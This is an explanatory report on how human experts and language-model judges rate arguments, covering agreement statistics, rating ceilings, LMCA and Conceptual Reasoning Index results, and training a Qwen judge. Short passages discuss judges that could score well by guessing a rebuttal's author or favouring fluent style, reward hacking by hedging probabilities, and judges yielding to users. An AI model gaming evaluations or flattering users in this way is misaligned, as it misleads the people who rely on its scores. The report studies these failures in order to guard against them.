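The studies by Marin and by Liu and their colleagues offer some indirect evidence that knowledge and experience help judges little. Finns who reported knowing more about the rules of argument were slightly better at recognising fallacies, but this advantage almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for thinking styles and scientific reasoning. Among the judges of the detective debates, experience in judging or taking part in debates did not reliably improve accuracy or reduce the influence of manipulation, and familiarity with the debate's particular style made no difference. Participants who said they knew detective stories and puzzles well were right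 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who knew them least. Liu and colleagues also cite research showing that courtroom judges, who have far more training, still make errors such as relying too heavily on the first information they receive.

These comparisons rely on self-reports. Someone who took a university course on argumentation years ago, or judged a few school debates, may have little in common with a judge who has ranked teams in hundreds of rounds and had to defend each result. Experienced people may also differ from others in ways unrelated to their experience. A better study would randomly assign some people to a course in judging, then have everyone evaluate the same arguments. Suitable measures exist. For example, in *Ability to evaluate arguments in scientific texts*, Muenchow, Richter and colleagues tested whether 225 university students could judge how plausible an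 argument was and recognise common fallacies.

A simpler remedy is to make judges follow a procedure. Liu and colleagues suggest asking them to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before choosing a side, which is close to what WUDC judges already do. They cite research in which checklists made court judges' decisions more alike. But judges can agree and still be wrong, and Liu and colleagues didn't test whether a checklist would have helped their participants find the culprit. The participants had only one practice debate, with feedback on how to compare the two sides, before they gave their verdicts.

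## How agreement between judges is measured

Conceptual questions have no answer key, so researchers score a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of other judges, usually experts. High agreement shows that the judge could stand in for those experts on similar material, but not that the experts are right or that other people would agree with them. Training and checklists can also make judges agree without making their verdicts correct.

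In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) had a language model rate 1,600 summaries of news articles that three experts and five crowdworkers had already rated for qualities such as coherence and relevance. The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' averages, depending on the quality, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. Each crowdworker agreed fairly well with the other four (about 0.62), so they weren't answering at random. Yet the experts' averages predicted the crowdworkers' no better than the model's ratings did. Larger versions of the model mostly agreed more with the experts, but no version agreed with the crowdworkers.

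So this model agrees with only one of the two groups of human raters. The experts saw each other's scores before rating a second time, while the crowdworkers rated alone and only once. Narayanan can't determine whether this caused the gap in agreement. The gap could be smaller for arguments than for summaries.

### Four measures

The simplest measure of agreement is how often two judges give the same verdict, but it can make a useless judge look good. If an expert passes 30 of 100 rebuttals, a judge who rejects everything unread agrees with the expert 70% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

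κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement we would expect if each judge passed the same number of rebuttals but chose them at random. Suppose a second judge also passes 30 of the 100 rebuttals, including 20 of those the expert passed. The two agree on 20 passes and 60 rejections, so p_o is 0.80. By chance, both would pass 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the rebuttals and both would reject 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so p_e is 0.58.

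κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A judge who rejects everything gets a 0. By a common convention, 0.41 to 0.60 counts as moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial. For verdicts on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for verdicts that are close but not identical.

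The other three measures work directly on scores. Here are invented scores for three rebuttals to the library argument:

| Rebuttal | Experts | Model |
|---|---|---|
| The library could exempt readers on low incomes | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| People on waiting lists would wait longer | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| The story about the late husband's novel | 0.1 | 0.2 |

*Kendall's rank correlation*, or tau, uses only the order of the scores. It is the number of pairs that both judges put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. The model and the experts disagree only about the order of the first two rebuttals, so tau is (2 − 1) / 3 ≈ 0.33.

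*Pearson correlation* also takes the distances between scores into account. It measures how closely one judge's scores follow a straight line when plotted against the other's:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

The experts' scores (x) and the model's (y) both average 0.5. The experts' scores differ from that average by 0.4, 0 and −0.4, and the model's by 0.1, 0.2 and −0.3. This gives

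r = 0.16 / √(0.32 × 0.14) ≈ 0.76

Pearson's r is much higher than tau here because the model correctly scores the story well below the other two. If the model had given the story 0.55 instead of 0.2, tau would still be 0.33, but r would fall to 0.33.

The *weighted pairwise ranking error* is the measure mentioned earlier that Cooper and colleagues use for comparisons. A model loses the difference between the experts' scores for every pair it reverses, so lower is better. Here the model reverses one pair, which the experts had scored 0.9 and 0.5, so its loss is

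(0.4 + 0 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.13

A model that gave all three rebuttals the same score would be penalized half of each difference, or 0.27 on average, and one that reversed the whole order would be penalized 0.53. The researchers average the penalties within each position and then across positions. On the 2025 version of LMCA, random ratings scored 0.173 and the best model at the time scored 0.080. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports 0.050 for a newer model in a small test.

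Cooper and colleagues chose not to simply average the squared differences between the model's scores and the experts', because that measure rewards hedged scores. Suppose that every rebuttal deserves either 0 or 1 and a model identifies the right score 80% of the time. If it answers 0 or 1, its average squared error is 0.20. If it answers 0.2 or 0.8 instead, the error falls to 0.16, although the model is no better at telling which rebuttals deserve 1. On LMCA, only a few leading models beat the trivial strategy of giving every rebuttal the dataset's average overall score, a little over 0.3.

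### Ranking well with a poor kappa

Suppose that experts give four rebuttals 5, 4, 3 and 2 points, and a strict judge gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1. The order is the same and so are the distances, so tau and Pearson correlation are both 1 and the ranking error is 0. But the judges never give the same score. Chance alone would produce agreement in 3 out of 16 cases, so kappa is below zero:

κ = (0 − 0.19) / (1 − 0.19) ≈ −0.23

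Someone can rely on the strict judge to find the best of these rebuttals, but to publish every rebuttal with at least 3 points, they would first have to notice the strictness and add a point to each score.

This happens with real judges too. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had language models rate 631 debate speeches, each of which 15 people had already rated from 1 to 5. The larger models tended to rank the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores, especially to speeches by older computer systems. Llama-3.1-8B therefore had a higher weighted kappa than the larger Llama-3.1-70B, but a lower tau. They attribute this to the spread of the scores, since models whose scores were distributed like people's generally had higher kappas. Some of the difference may be noise, because they calculated kappa from pairs of raters who sometimes had only about 50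 speeches in common, whereas they calculated tau by comparing each model with the average of all 15 ratings for every speech.

Raw agreement can be even more misleading. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) uses the same 1,600 summaries as Narayanan. The experts' median fluency score was 5 out of 5 for 86% of the summaries, so a judge that always answered 5 would match the experts 86% of the time but couldn't rank the summaries. The model Gemma 3 matched the experts only 13% of the time, mostly because it scored more strictly, but its ranking had a modest positive correlation with theirs (a tau of 0.25).

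Reporting more than one measure can keep researchers from being misled. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 models on checking answers against a reference answer. Thirty-six had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human raters, but nine of those failed a second test, which used kappa to check whether they agreed with people as closely as people agreed with each other. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning in German law, adds the average difference in points between the judge and the human graders, which shows how strict the judge is, and a kappa for whether they agree on who passes.

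### Turning pairwise verdicts into a ranking

Many studies ask judges only which of two arguments is better. To turn such verdicts into a ranking, researchers often use the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives every argument a positive score s such that

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

If argument A beats argument B in 15 of 20 comparisons, the best estimate of P(A beats B) is 0.75, so A's score is three times B's. Only the ratio of the scores matters, so 3 and 1 work as well as 30 and 10. The formula for reward models given earlier is the same model, with the score s = e^r.

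The scores also predict the results of comparisons that nobody has made. If A's score is three times B's and B's is twice C's, then A's is six times C's, and A should beat C in 6 out of 7 cases (86%). Judges therefore need to compare only some of the 1,225 pairs that 50 arguments form. A computer finds the scores that make the recorded verdicts most probable. Ocampo and colleagues count each tie as a win for both sides. If an argument wins every comparison, its best-fitting score is infinite, so researchers have to add an assumption that keeps the scores finite.

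The model fails when preferences run in a circle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in 15 of 20 comparisons. The first two results imply that A's score is nine times C's, so A should beat C 90% of the time, but it wins only 25%. No set of scores fits all three results. The best fit gives all three arguments equal scores, which predicts a 50% chance for every pair even though the judges had a clear favourite in each. If nobody had compared A with C, the model would have ranked A first, with no sign of a problem.

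Majority preferences can form a circle even when every judge is consistent. For example, one judge might care most about logic and rank the arguments A, B, C, a second might care most about clarity and rank them B, C, A, and a third might care most about evidence and rank them C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Asking all judges to use a single standard, as in the dataset that Ocampo and colleagues used, removes this cause of circles. Researchers can also compare the model's predictions with the actual verdicts for each pair and look for large errors.

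### How closely the LMCA raters agreed

Scoring a model by its agreement with experts makes sense only if the experts agree. To check this, Cooper and colleagues took a random set of 52 rebuttals to 19 positions. Four raters scored all of them, a fifth scored the first 43 and a sixth the first 23. None of the raters saw the others' initial ratings. Emery Cooper, the main rater, didn't know which rebuttals belonged to the test, though the other raters usually did.

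The raters then spent seven to eight hours in two meetings discussing their differences and revising their scores, and continued for some time in writing. Their instructions were to change a score only because of an argument about the rebuttal itself, not just because others disagreed.

The researchers measured disagreement with a weighted average of the differences on the rubric's scores. Half of it is the difference in the overall score, a fifth is the difference in the product of centrality and strength, and the other four scores supply the rest. (When a rater finds a rebuttal very unclear, only the clarity and overall scores count.) For the rebuttal to approval voting, Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld gave overall scores of 0.35 and 0.29 and products of 0.34 and 0.21, and agreed on everything else. Their disagreement was

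0.5 × 0.06 + 0.2 × 0.13 ≈ 0.06

For the rebuttal about people without legs, where they differed widely, the same calculation gives about 0.40.

The table shows how far the raters were from the average of everyone's final ratings. Each range runs from the closest rater to the most distant one.

| | All 52 rebuttals | The 23 that all six rated |
|---|---|---|
| First ratings | 0.081–0.127 | 0.064–0.149 |
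| Final ratings | 0.058–0.069 | 0.044–0.065 |

GPT-5, the best model at the time, was 0.169 away from the raters' average on the full set, further than any of the raters had been before the discussion. The comparison somewhat favours the raters, because the average includes their own ratings but not GPT-5's. The final ratings are also not independent, since the raters had just spent hours persuading each other.

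Apart from differences of interpretation, raters' scores most often differed widely because they disagreed about how much detail a rebuttal needs to refute a position. Large differences in correctness scores often arose because a rater had carelessly estimated what share of a rebuttal's claims were true, and the raters usually resolved these easily. They also found scores in the middle of the scale harder to pin down. If one rater gave a strength of 0.4 and another 0.6, they sometimes couldn't find a concrete reason for the difference, but they usually could if the scores were 0.01 and 0.1.

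After the discussion, all but three of the large disagreements had shrunk to 0.3 or less between any two raters. The three exceptions, described earlier, were over the example about legs, the proposal to relocate households, and how to read a text.

### The ceiling

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the current LMCA score as the Pearson correlation between a model's overall scores and the experts' average overall scores, multiplied by 100. Even an ideal judge wouldn't score 100, because expert ratings contain noise. Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between experts that the *ceiling*, the best score an ideal judge could reach, is about 85, or a correlation of 0.85.

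A simple model shows how agreement between raters determines a ceiling. Suppose that each rating is the sum of a part that all experts would share and random noise, and that the shared part accounts for 72% of the variation in the ratings. If a second, similar group of experts rated the same rebuttals, only the shared part would carry over, so the two sets of ratings would have a correlation of 0.72. An ideal judge gives exactly the shared part. Since this judge adds no noise, its correlation with one set of ratings is higher:

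√0.72 ≈ 0.85

*Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) derives this relationship for datasets in which some items have more ratings, or noisier ones, than others. Cumlin tested it by splitting the raters in each of four datasets into two halves and comparing the square of the estimated ceiling with the correlation between the halves. The two were close in all four datasets, and for film ratings both were 0.73.

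The ceiling is therefore higher than a typical expert would score. In the simple model, a second expert as noisy as the first would score 72, so a language model scoring 78 would agree with the ratings better than that expert would and still have room to improve.

More ratings per item raise the ceiling, because random errors partly cancel out. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) calculates this for ratings of how safe a street looks in a photograph, on which people agree very little. The ceiling is 0.37 with one rating per image, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty. Most rebuttals in LMCA have only one rating, which partly explains the ceiling of 85, so that ceiling is not a fixed limit on how well anyone can judge arguments. For some datasets, nobody can estimate a ceiling from the ratings. The one that Ocampo and colleagues used, for example, has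 only one crowdworker's verdict for each comparison.

Errors that all the experts share don't lower the ceiling. If every rater overlooks the same flaw in a rebuttal, their ratings agree, and the "ideal" judge in the calculation overlooks it too. A judge who noticed the flaw would score lower. In Narayanan's study, the experts and the crowdworkers each had a high ceiling, around 0.9, although the two groups' ratings were almost unrelated.

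### Whether to average the ratings

The ceiling calculation treats differences between raters as noise around a single correct score. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* argues instead that conflicting verdicts can be equally valid. On this view, researchers should publish every individual rating, report who the raters were, and build models that predict the range of verdicts instead of the average.

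Averages hide how much raters disagree. Four raters gave the rebuttal to the relocation proposal overall scores of 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70. The average is 0.42, the same as if all four had given it that score. A majority vote can remove a minority's view entirely. Only 24 of the 103 argument-quality datasets that the survey examined include individual ratings, and the creators of three datasets had excluded raters for disagreeing with the others.

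The survey also used Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works with any number of raters, to compare agreement within three groups that had rated the same 304 arguments. For overall quality, alpha was 0.44 among experts, who had developed the rating scheme, 0.23 among students new to the task and 0.14 among crowdworkers. A model that perfectly predicted the experts' average ratings would have been practically useless for predicting the students'.

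However, careless rating also lowers alpha, so low agreement doesn't show that the disagreement is worth keeping. The survey acknowledges this but doesn't try to separate carelessness from worthwhile disagreement. The LMCA test does so to some extent. Before seeing anyone else's ratings, Cooper rechecked most of her own, with the verdicts of the best model judges at hand. Her distance from the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077, and she felt that the rechecking had helped much more than the models had. A difference that disappears on rereading was probably a slip, and averaging is a sensible way to reduce the effect of slips.

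The disagreement about the legs example is better evidence for the opposing view, because it remained after hours of discussion. An average of 0.63 doesn't show that three raters found the rebuttal strong and one didn't.

Anyone who keeps the ratings separate still needs a way to identify mistaken ones. For example, a score of 0.9 for the objection to Premise 1 of the Aunt Dahlia argument rests on a misreading of the premise, and without such a way it would be treated as another valid perspective. One option is to let raters discuss their differences and then publish whatever disagreement remains. Cooper and colleagues do something close to this, and keep each original rating alongside the revised one. But a reward in reinforcement learning has to be a single number, so a developer who trains a model on such ratings must still decide how much weight to give each rater.

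## Language models as judges of arguments

A prompted judge is a language model that rates arguments by following instructions, without any training for the task. It works much faster than an expert. The reliability of its verdicts depends on the model, the kind of argument and, to some extent, how the researchers run it.

### How a prompted judge works

Cooper and colleagues used a fairly typical prompt for their first tests on LMCA. It contains:

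1. The position and the rebuttal, each between clearly marked lines.
2. The main question, how far the rebuttal refutes the position, followed by questions about insight, clarity, errors and irrelevant material.
3. A description of three points on the scale. A rebuttal should get 1 if it refutes the position and is otherwise good, 0.5 if it poses a significant problem and has no extremely obvious answer, and 0 if it poses no real problem or makes no sense.
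4. An instruction to think step by step and then give a number in a fixed format, which a program can read.

This is much shorter than the guide for the human raters and leaves out some of its rules, such as the rule that a rebuttal should score very low if it refutes only one of two equally plausible readings of a position. Without these rules, a model loses marks when its standard differs from the guide's, even if that standard is reasonable.

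Researchers can give the model more guidance by adding worked examples. If LMCA already contains three rated rebuttals to a position, they can show the model the full rubric and all three rebuttals with their scores, then ask it to rate a fourth that another model has just written. Cooper and colleagues describe the resulting ratings as fairly accurate.

To compare two arguments, researchers give a model both and ask which is better. Allowing a tie can change the model's answer. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o questions that divide people and found that it often picked a side unless the prompt listed a neutral answer. They therefore allowed ties when they used models as judges.

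A model's output is partly random, so researchers often run the same prompt several times and average the scores or take the majority verdict. In comparisons, they can also swap the order of the two arguments. Suppose a judge compares a rebuttal about exempting poor readers from library fines with one about longer waiting times, and prefers whichever comes first. It is sensible to record a tie, because the judge has only shown a preference for the first position.

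It is less clear how much reasoning before answering helps the judge. In the 2025 tests on LMCA, extended "thinking" helped little. Sternlicht and colleagues found that asking for reasons slightly improved most of the larger models and made some smaller ones worse, perhaps partly because their answers no longer had the right format. In a test in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, reasoning reduced the ranking error of Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model, from 0.065 to 0.050. Most of the 2025 models gained less, but the test is too small to establish that newer models make better use of reasoning.

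### Rating whole speeches

In 2025, Sternlicht and colleagues had 23 language models score 631 debate speeches that IBM had collected to test Project Debater, a computer system it built to debate people. Expert human debaters gave 152 of the speeches, which IBM transcribed from recordings. Six automatic methods produced the other 479. One used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, while others strung together arguments that people had written. The speeches average about 600 words and cover 76 topics. Fifteen experienced raters scored each speech from 1 to 5 for how good an opening speech it was for its side, and the models received nearly the same instructions.

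Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did consistently worse than larger ones. Some of the larger models agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with each other, and Qwen-72B did slightly better. But size and general ability didn't guarantee good judging. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 ranked the speeches less accurately than several less advanced models.

The larger models scored more strictly than people, which explains why they ranked well but could have a poor kappa. They were strict mostly toward the artificial speeches. Qwen-72B gave the experts' speeches an average of about 4, as people did, but it gave the GPT-2 speeches about 1.5, almost two points less than people gave them. The model was not necessarily wrong, because GPT-2 wrote fluent text with weak arguments and the human raters may have been too generous. But someone who needs scores that mean the same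 as a person's would have to correct the model's scores by different amounts for different kinds of speech.

The range of quality in this dataset also makes ranking easier. A judge gets credit for placing an expert's speech above a jumble of extracted sentences, which requires much less skill than choosing between two expert speeches.

Sternlicht and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches, two for each topic, and had the best judge from each of five model families rate them. All five judges rated GPT-4.1's speeches higher on average than those by human experts. The judges included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, so the result can't be due only to a model favouring its own writing.

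No people rated the new speeches. The judges had agreed with people about speeches by experts and GPT-2, but that agreement may not extend to GPT-4.1, which writes very differently from both. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the experts, because a transcript of speech usually reads less smoothly than written text. When the researchers analysed the reasons Llama 3.3 70B gave for its scores, GPT-4.1's speeches stood out for clarity and coherence, the qualities most likely to suffer in a transcript. The judges could still be right, since newer models out-persuaded elite debaters in the British experiment described earlier, though only when the models could write more and faster.

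### Choosing the better of two arguments

In 2026, Ocampo and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as judges of paired arguments. The models had 7 to 104 billion parameters. Each model saw two arguments on the same topic and had to answer "A", "B" or "Tie" for one standard at a time, either logical, rhetorical or dialectical quality. The dataset has 1,271 arguments on 20 topics.

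The researchers tried three prompts. The simplest only named the standard. The second added three clear-cut examples from the same topic, one for each possible answer. The third listed more specific questions, such as which argument's premises were more acceptable, more relevant and more nearly sufficient. They call this last prompt "chain-of-thought", although the models could output only the verdict and so could not write out any reasoning.

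The best model, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, reached a kappa of 0.493 with the crowdworkers' verdicts, which counts as moderate agreement. Rankings built from its verdicts correlated with those built from the crowdworkers' at 0.33 to 0.48, depending on the type of correlation. These figures are hard to interpret because only one crowdworker judged each pair. A kappa of 0.49 could be close to the best possible if crowdworkers often disagree with each other, as they did about the 304 arguments mentioned earlier, but if they mostly agree, the model still makes many mistakes.

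The models were much more consistent than accurate. Across three runs of the same comparison, a model's verdict changed in at most 7.75% of cases. The smaller models were more stable than the larger ones but less accurate. Because a judge mostly repeats the same mistakes, running a prompt again removes only a small part of its error.

Combining different models may help more. Some models matched the crowdworkers about as well as the best one did but agreed only weakly with it, which suggests that they made different mistakes. Here is an invented example of what that can be worth. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right in

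0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 ≈ 78%

of cases. Three judges that always agree would stay at 70%. Real models fall somewhere in between, since they learn from much of the same text.

Other open models did badly at judging quality. *ArgBench* includes nine tasks that test this, such as picking the better of two arguments or rating one as low, medium or high in quality. Ajjour and colleagues report average F1 scores of 0.37 to 0.40, where 1 is perfect, for the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Random guessing would score about 0.4 on these tasks if every answer were equally common, and less if some answers were rarer, so these models may have been hardly better than chance. The larger version wasn't clearly better than the smaller one, and worked examples raised scores by at most 0.03. We can infer little about the strongest models of late 2026 from open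 models of this generation, but the results matter to anyone who wants a judge that is cheap to run.

### Progress on LMCA

The tests on LMCA cover stronger models and use expert ratings. In September 2025, Cooper and colleagues published the ranking errors of more than 40 models, measured on 856 pairs of rebuttals to 255 positions. The error is lower for better judges. Here are some of the results:

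| Judge | Ranking error |
|---|---|
| Random ratings | 0.173 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.158 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.103 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |

The margins of error are around 0.02, so the order of the top few models is uncertain. But newer models usually judged better than older ones from the same company, and larger models better than smaller ones. Three of the smallest and cheapest models did about as badly as random ratings.

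A model's place in the table depends partly on what the test measures. Gemini 2.5 Flash ordered rebuttals better than GPT-5 nano, with an error of 0.118 against 0.152. But GPT-5 nano's scores were closer to the expert's on the weighted average of differences described earlier, which also uses absolute scores (0.312 against 0.375). Gemini 2.5 Flash is therefore the better choice of the two for selecting the best of several rebuttals, and GPT-5 nano is better for producing scores that mean roughly what an expert's do, although neither was among the best by either measure.

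To see how far GPT-5 was from expert level, the researchers compared it with three other members of their team. Each had independently rated some of the rebuttals that Emery Cooper, the main rater, had also rated. The table shows the average distance from Cooper's first ratings:

| Second expert | Rebuttals | Expert's distance | GPT-5's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
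| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

GPT-5's ratings were about 30 to 50% further from Cooper's than the other experts' ratings were. The experts had the advantage of having worked with Cooper and used the same detailed guide. But GPT-5 also had an advantage in the published ranking, because Cooper had rechecked some of the ratings that differed most from those of the best model judges. Any mistake she corrected improved the models' scores, and nobody looked as hard for mistakes in ratings where the models agreed with her.

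### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues combined the enlarged LMCA with two other tests into the Conceptual Reasoning Index. LMCA makes up 60% of the index, which runs from 0 for random guessing to 100 for the highest possible score. Higher is better, unlike with the ranking error.

Only LMCA asks the model to judge arguments. The second test, ACCoRD, counts for 20% and checks whether a model's opinions are logically consistent. For example, one copy of a model might estimate the probability that determinism is true, while another estimates the probability that determinism is true and nobody has free will. The second estimate shouldn't be higher, because two claims can't be more likely to both be true than either is on its own. The third test, DTBench, counts for the remaining 20% and has 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, especially situations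 in which someone can predict a model's behaviour or the model deals with copies of itself.

As of August 10, 2026, the best model on the index was Claude Opus 5, with 73.6 (give or take 2.1). The highest realistic score is around 91, because noise in the expert ratings limits a judge to about 85 on LMCA, while a model could get everything right on the other two tests:

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

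Opus 5's 73.6 is its score on the whole index, which combines LMCA, the test of judging arguments, with DTBench and ACCoRD. In an invented example, a model with 98 on DTBench would reach 73.6 with 60 on LMCA and 90 on ACCoRD, or with 73 on LMCA and 51 on ACCoRD, but it would be a much better judge in the second case. The separate LMCA score, which Epoch AI also tracks, is therefore a better measure of judging. It can't be compared with the errors from 2025, because it is based on a correlation over all the rebuttals, while the error only compares rebuttals to the same position.

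Index scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, though the August scores don't include models released afterward. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that, if the trend continues, LMCA will start to saturate in about August 2027, with the best models scoring too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. DTBench is already nearly saturated, since Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of its questions correctly.

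Saturation would mean that models predict these experts' ratings about as well as the noise allows. But Cooper and colleagues warned in 2025 that a judge could probably score well on LMCA without assessing the arguments. Rebuttals written by models are disproportionately weak, while the long ones written by the researchers are almost always strong and have a recognisable style. A judge that rated rebuttals by who seemed to have written them would score better than it deserved, and would misrate strong rebuttals by models and weak ones by researchers.

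### Order and length

When a prompted judge compares two texts, their order can change the verdict. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists results from Lech Mazur's test of this effect. In April 2026, the best of 27 models, Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro, still changed its verdict in 19.8% of cases when the order was swapped. If no two texts are equally good, one of the two verdicts in each of those cases must be wrong, so a user who asks only once, in a random order, will get the wrong answer at least 9.9% of the time.

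Some of these reversals may be due to chance rather than order, because a model can give different verdicts on the same prompt. Asking the model twice in each order would separate the two causes. Either way, a reversal is a sign that the judge has no firm preference. Rating each rebuttal alone avoids order effects, but the judge can then no longer compare the rebuttals directly.

Judges may also react to length. Fronset's *Answer Length Sways Judges, and the Direction Depends on the Task* compares the answers that model judges preferred with those they rejected, on tasks the company's customers might want done. Preferred translations were shorter on average, at 1,150 tokens (words or parts of words) against 1,699, while preferred document analyses were longer, at 6,422 against 3,405. The results are weak evidence of bias, since a good analysis may need to be longer and a translation with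 extra commentary is probably worse. But they do suggest that a fixed penalty for length would be a mistake.

None of these tasks involved rating rebuttals, where length is a particular problem. A longer rebuttal can give more reasons, and in LMCA the researchers' own long rebuttals usually deserved their high scores. A judge that scored rebuttals by length alone would therefore be right about many of them. Researchers could test for this bias by adding a paragraph that restates the rebuttal's point and checking whether the score rises. Radharapu and colleagues took the simpler precaution of limiting the answers in their comparisons to about 100 words.

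### Fluent but weak rebuttals

Model judges can also favor text that sounds like good argument, which is a more serious error for anyone who uses models both to write and to judge. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tests Qwen 3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, on 100 rebuttals that the expert had scored at 0.1 or lower. Models had written 58 of them and people 42. Qwen gave the model-written rebuttals an average score of 0.72 and the human-written ones 0.62. It scored 29% of the model-written rebuttals at 0.9 or higher, compared with 10% of the human-written ones.

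So Qwen rated both groups' rebuttals far too highly, especially the models'. It may have treated a fluent, confident style as a sign of quality. But part of the difference probably comes from how Cooper and colleagues selected the model-written rebuttals for LMCA, which made a model more likely than usual to overrate the weak ones. They didn't select weak human-written rebuttals this way. The selection was based on other models, so its effect on Qwen may be small.

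Language models that judged debate speeches gave GPT-2's speeches lower scores than people did, and gave GPT-4.1's speeches higher scores than those of expert debaters, so they don't simply favour machine-written text. They may prefer fluent, well-organised writing, or they may be judging correctly that GPT-2 argues badly and GPT-4.1 argues well. To separate these explanations, researchers need texts whose style doesn't match the quality of their arguments, such as a polished version of the objection to Premise 1 of the Aunt Dahlia argument and a clumsy version of the objection to Premise 2.

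### Taking sides and giving way

Radharapu and colleagues found another difference between how models answer and how they judge. They collected about 900 questions on which people disagree, such as whether it is better to have a large social circle or a few close friends. When asked directly, five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, often gave a neutral or nuanced answer. When the same models judged a short case for "yes" and a short case for "no", they usually preferred one, even though they could declare a tie. This happened both when they compared the two texts and when they rated each separately from 0 to 10.

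Radharapu and colleagues count this as taking a stance, but in many cases it needn't be, because a judge can find the case for close friends better argued without believing that close friends are better. Their other results support this reading. The judges considered reasoning and presentation, and when the researchers replaced the texts with single words such as "yes" and "no", the judges became extremely neutral and gave both very low scores. Treating the verdict as an answer to the question is dangerous. If a developer used these verdicts as a training reward, the model in training could learn to take sides on questions where it used to give balanced answers.

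A model acting as judge could also give in when somebody argues with it, since developers train models partly to please users. The 2025 ranking on LMCA showed no sign that such training makes newer models worse judges, but nobody argued with the judge in those tests. Radharapu and colleagues observed that models judging a debate between two other models mostly kept their initial stance, whoever was debating, but this doesn't show how a judge would react to a user who disputes its score.

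A direct test would have to include both replies that add nothing to an objection and replies that give a good reason to raise its score. Suppose a judge gives the objection to Premise 1 a score of 0.1, and the user just insists that the premise obviously contains an "ought". A good judge would keep its score. But if the judge gave the good objection 0.1, and the user pointed out that nobody can accept Premise 2 without accepting all of Aunt Dahlia's moral beliefs, a good judge would raise it. If the test included only the first kind of reply, a judge that never changed its scores would do well.

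### Training a judge on expert ratings

Researchers can adjust the model instead of improving the prompt. The team behind LMCA did this with Qwen 3.6-27B in August 2026, and *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes the method and results. The team trained the model to give a rating immediately, without any reasoning, because LMCA contains mostly scores and few comments. Training it on examples of good reasoning about rebuttals would have required experts to write them, which takes much longer than giving scores.

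The prompt asks for a single digit from 0 to 9. Instead of letting the model pick one at random, the researchers calculate the average digit, weighted by the probability that the model assigns to each. For example, if the model gives 8 a probability of 70%, 7 a probability of 20% and 2 a probability of 10%, its rating is

0.7 × 8 + 0.2 × 7 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.2

or 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same rebuttal always gets the same rating, so there is no need to repeat the prompt. In a preliminary test before any training, this method cost Qwen little accuracy. Its ranking error was 0.108, compared with 0.100 when it wrote out its reasoning and the researchers averaged three attempts.

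During training, the team could have rewarded the model only for getting the average right. But a model could then learn to answer a rebuttal that deserves a middling score by giving half of the probability to 0 and half to 9. The average would be 4.5, although neither digit is anywhere near the right rating. To prevent this, the researchers specified a target probability for every digit. The targets follow a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on the expert's rating. If μ is that rating on the digit scale and σ is the width of the curve, the target t for digit k is proportional to

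e^(−(k − μ)² / (2σ²))

Suppose that the expert's rating corresponds to 3 and the curve has a width of 1 (chosen here for illustration). The target is then about 40% for the digit 3, 24% each for 2 and 4, 5% each for 1 and 5, and almost nothing for the rest. Training adjusts the model to minimise the cross-entropy

−Σ t_k × log p_k

where p_k is the model's own probability for digit k. This penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities match the targets. The model loses a little by favouring 4 over 3 and a lot by favouring 9, which makes sense because the expert might well have given a 4 on another day.

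The researchers trained Qwen with LoRA, a common technique that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. They split the data into training and test sets in five different ways and trained the model separately on each split, with three passes through the training set. In all five cases, the trained judge ranked the test rebuttals better than the original model did. It closed about half the gap between the original model and Opus 4.8, and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both Claude models wrote out their reasoning and had three attempts.

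For one of the five divisions, the team also tried longer training:

| Ranking error on test rebuttals | Before training | 3 passes | 12 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| In English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| In Mandarin translation | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

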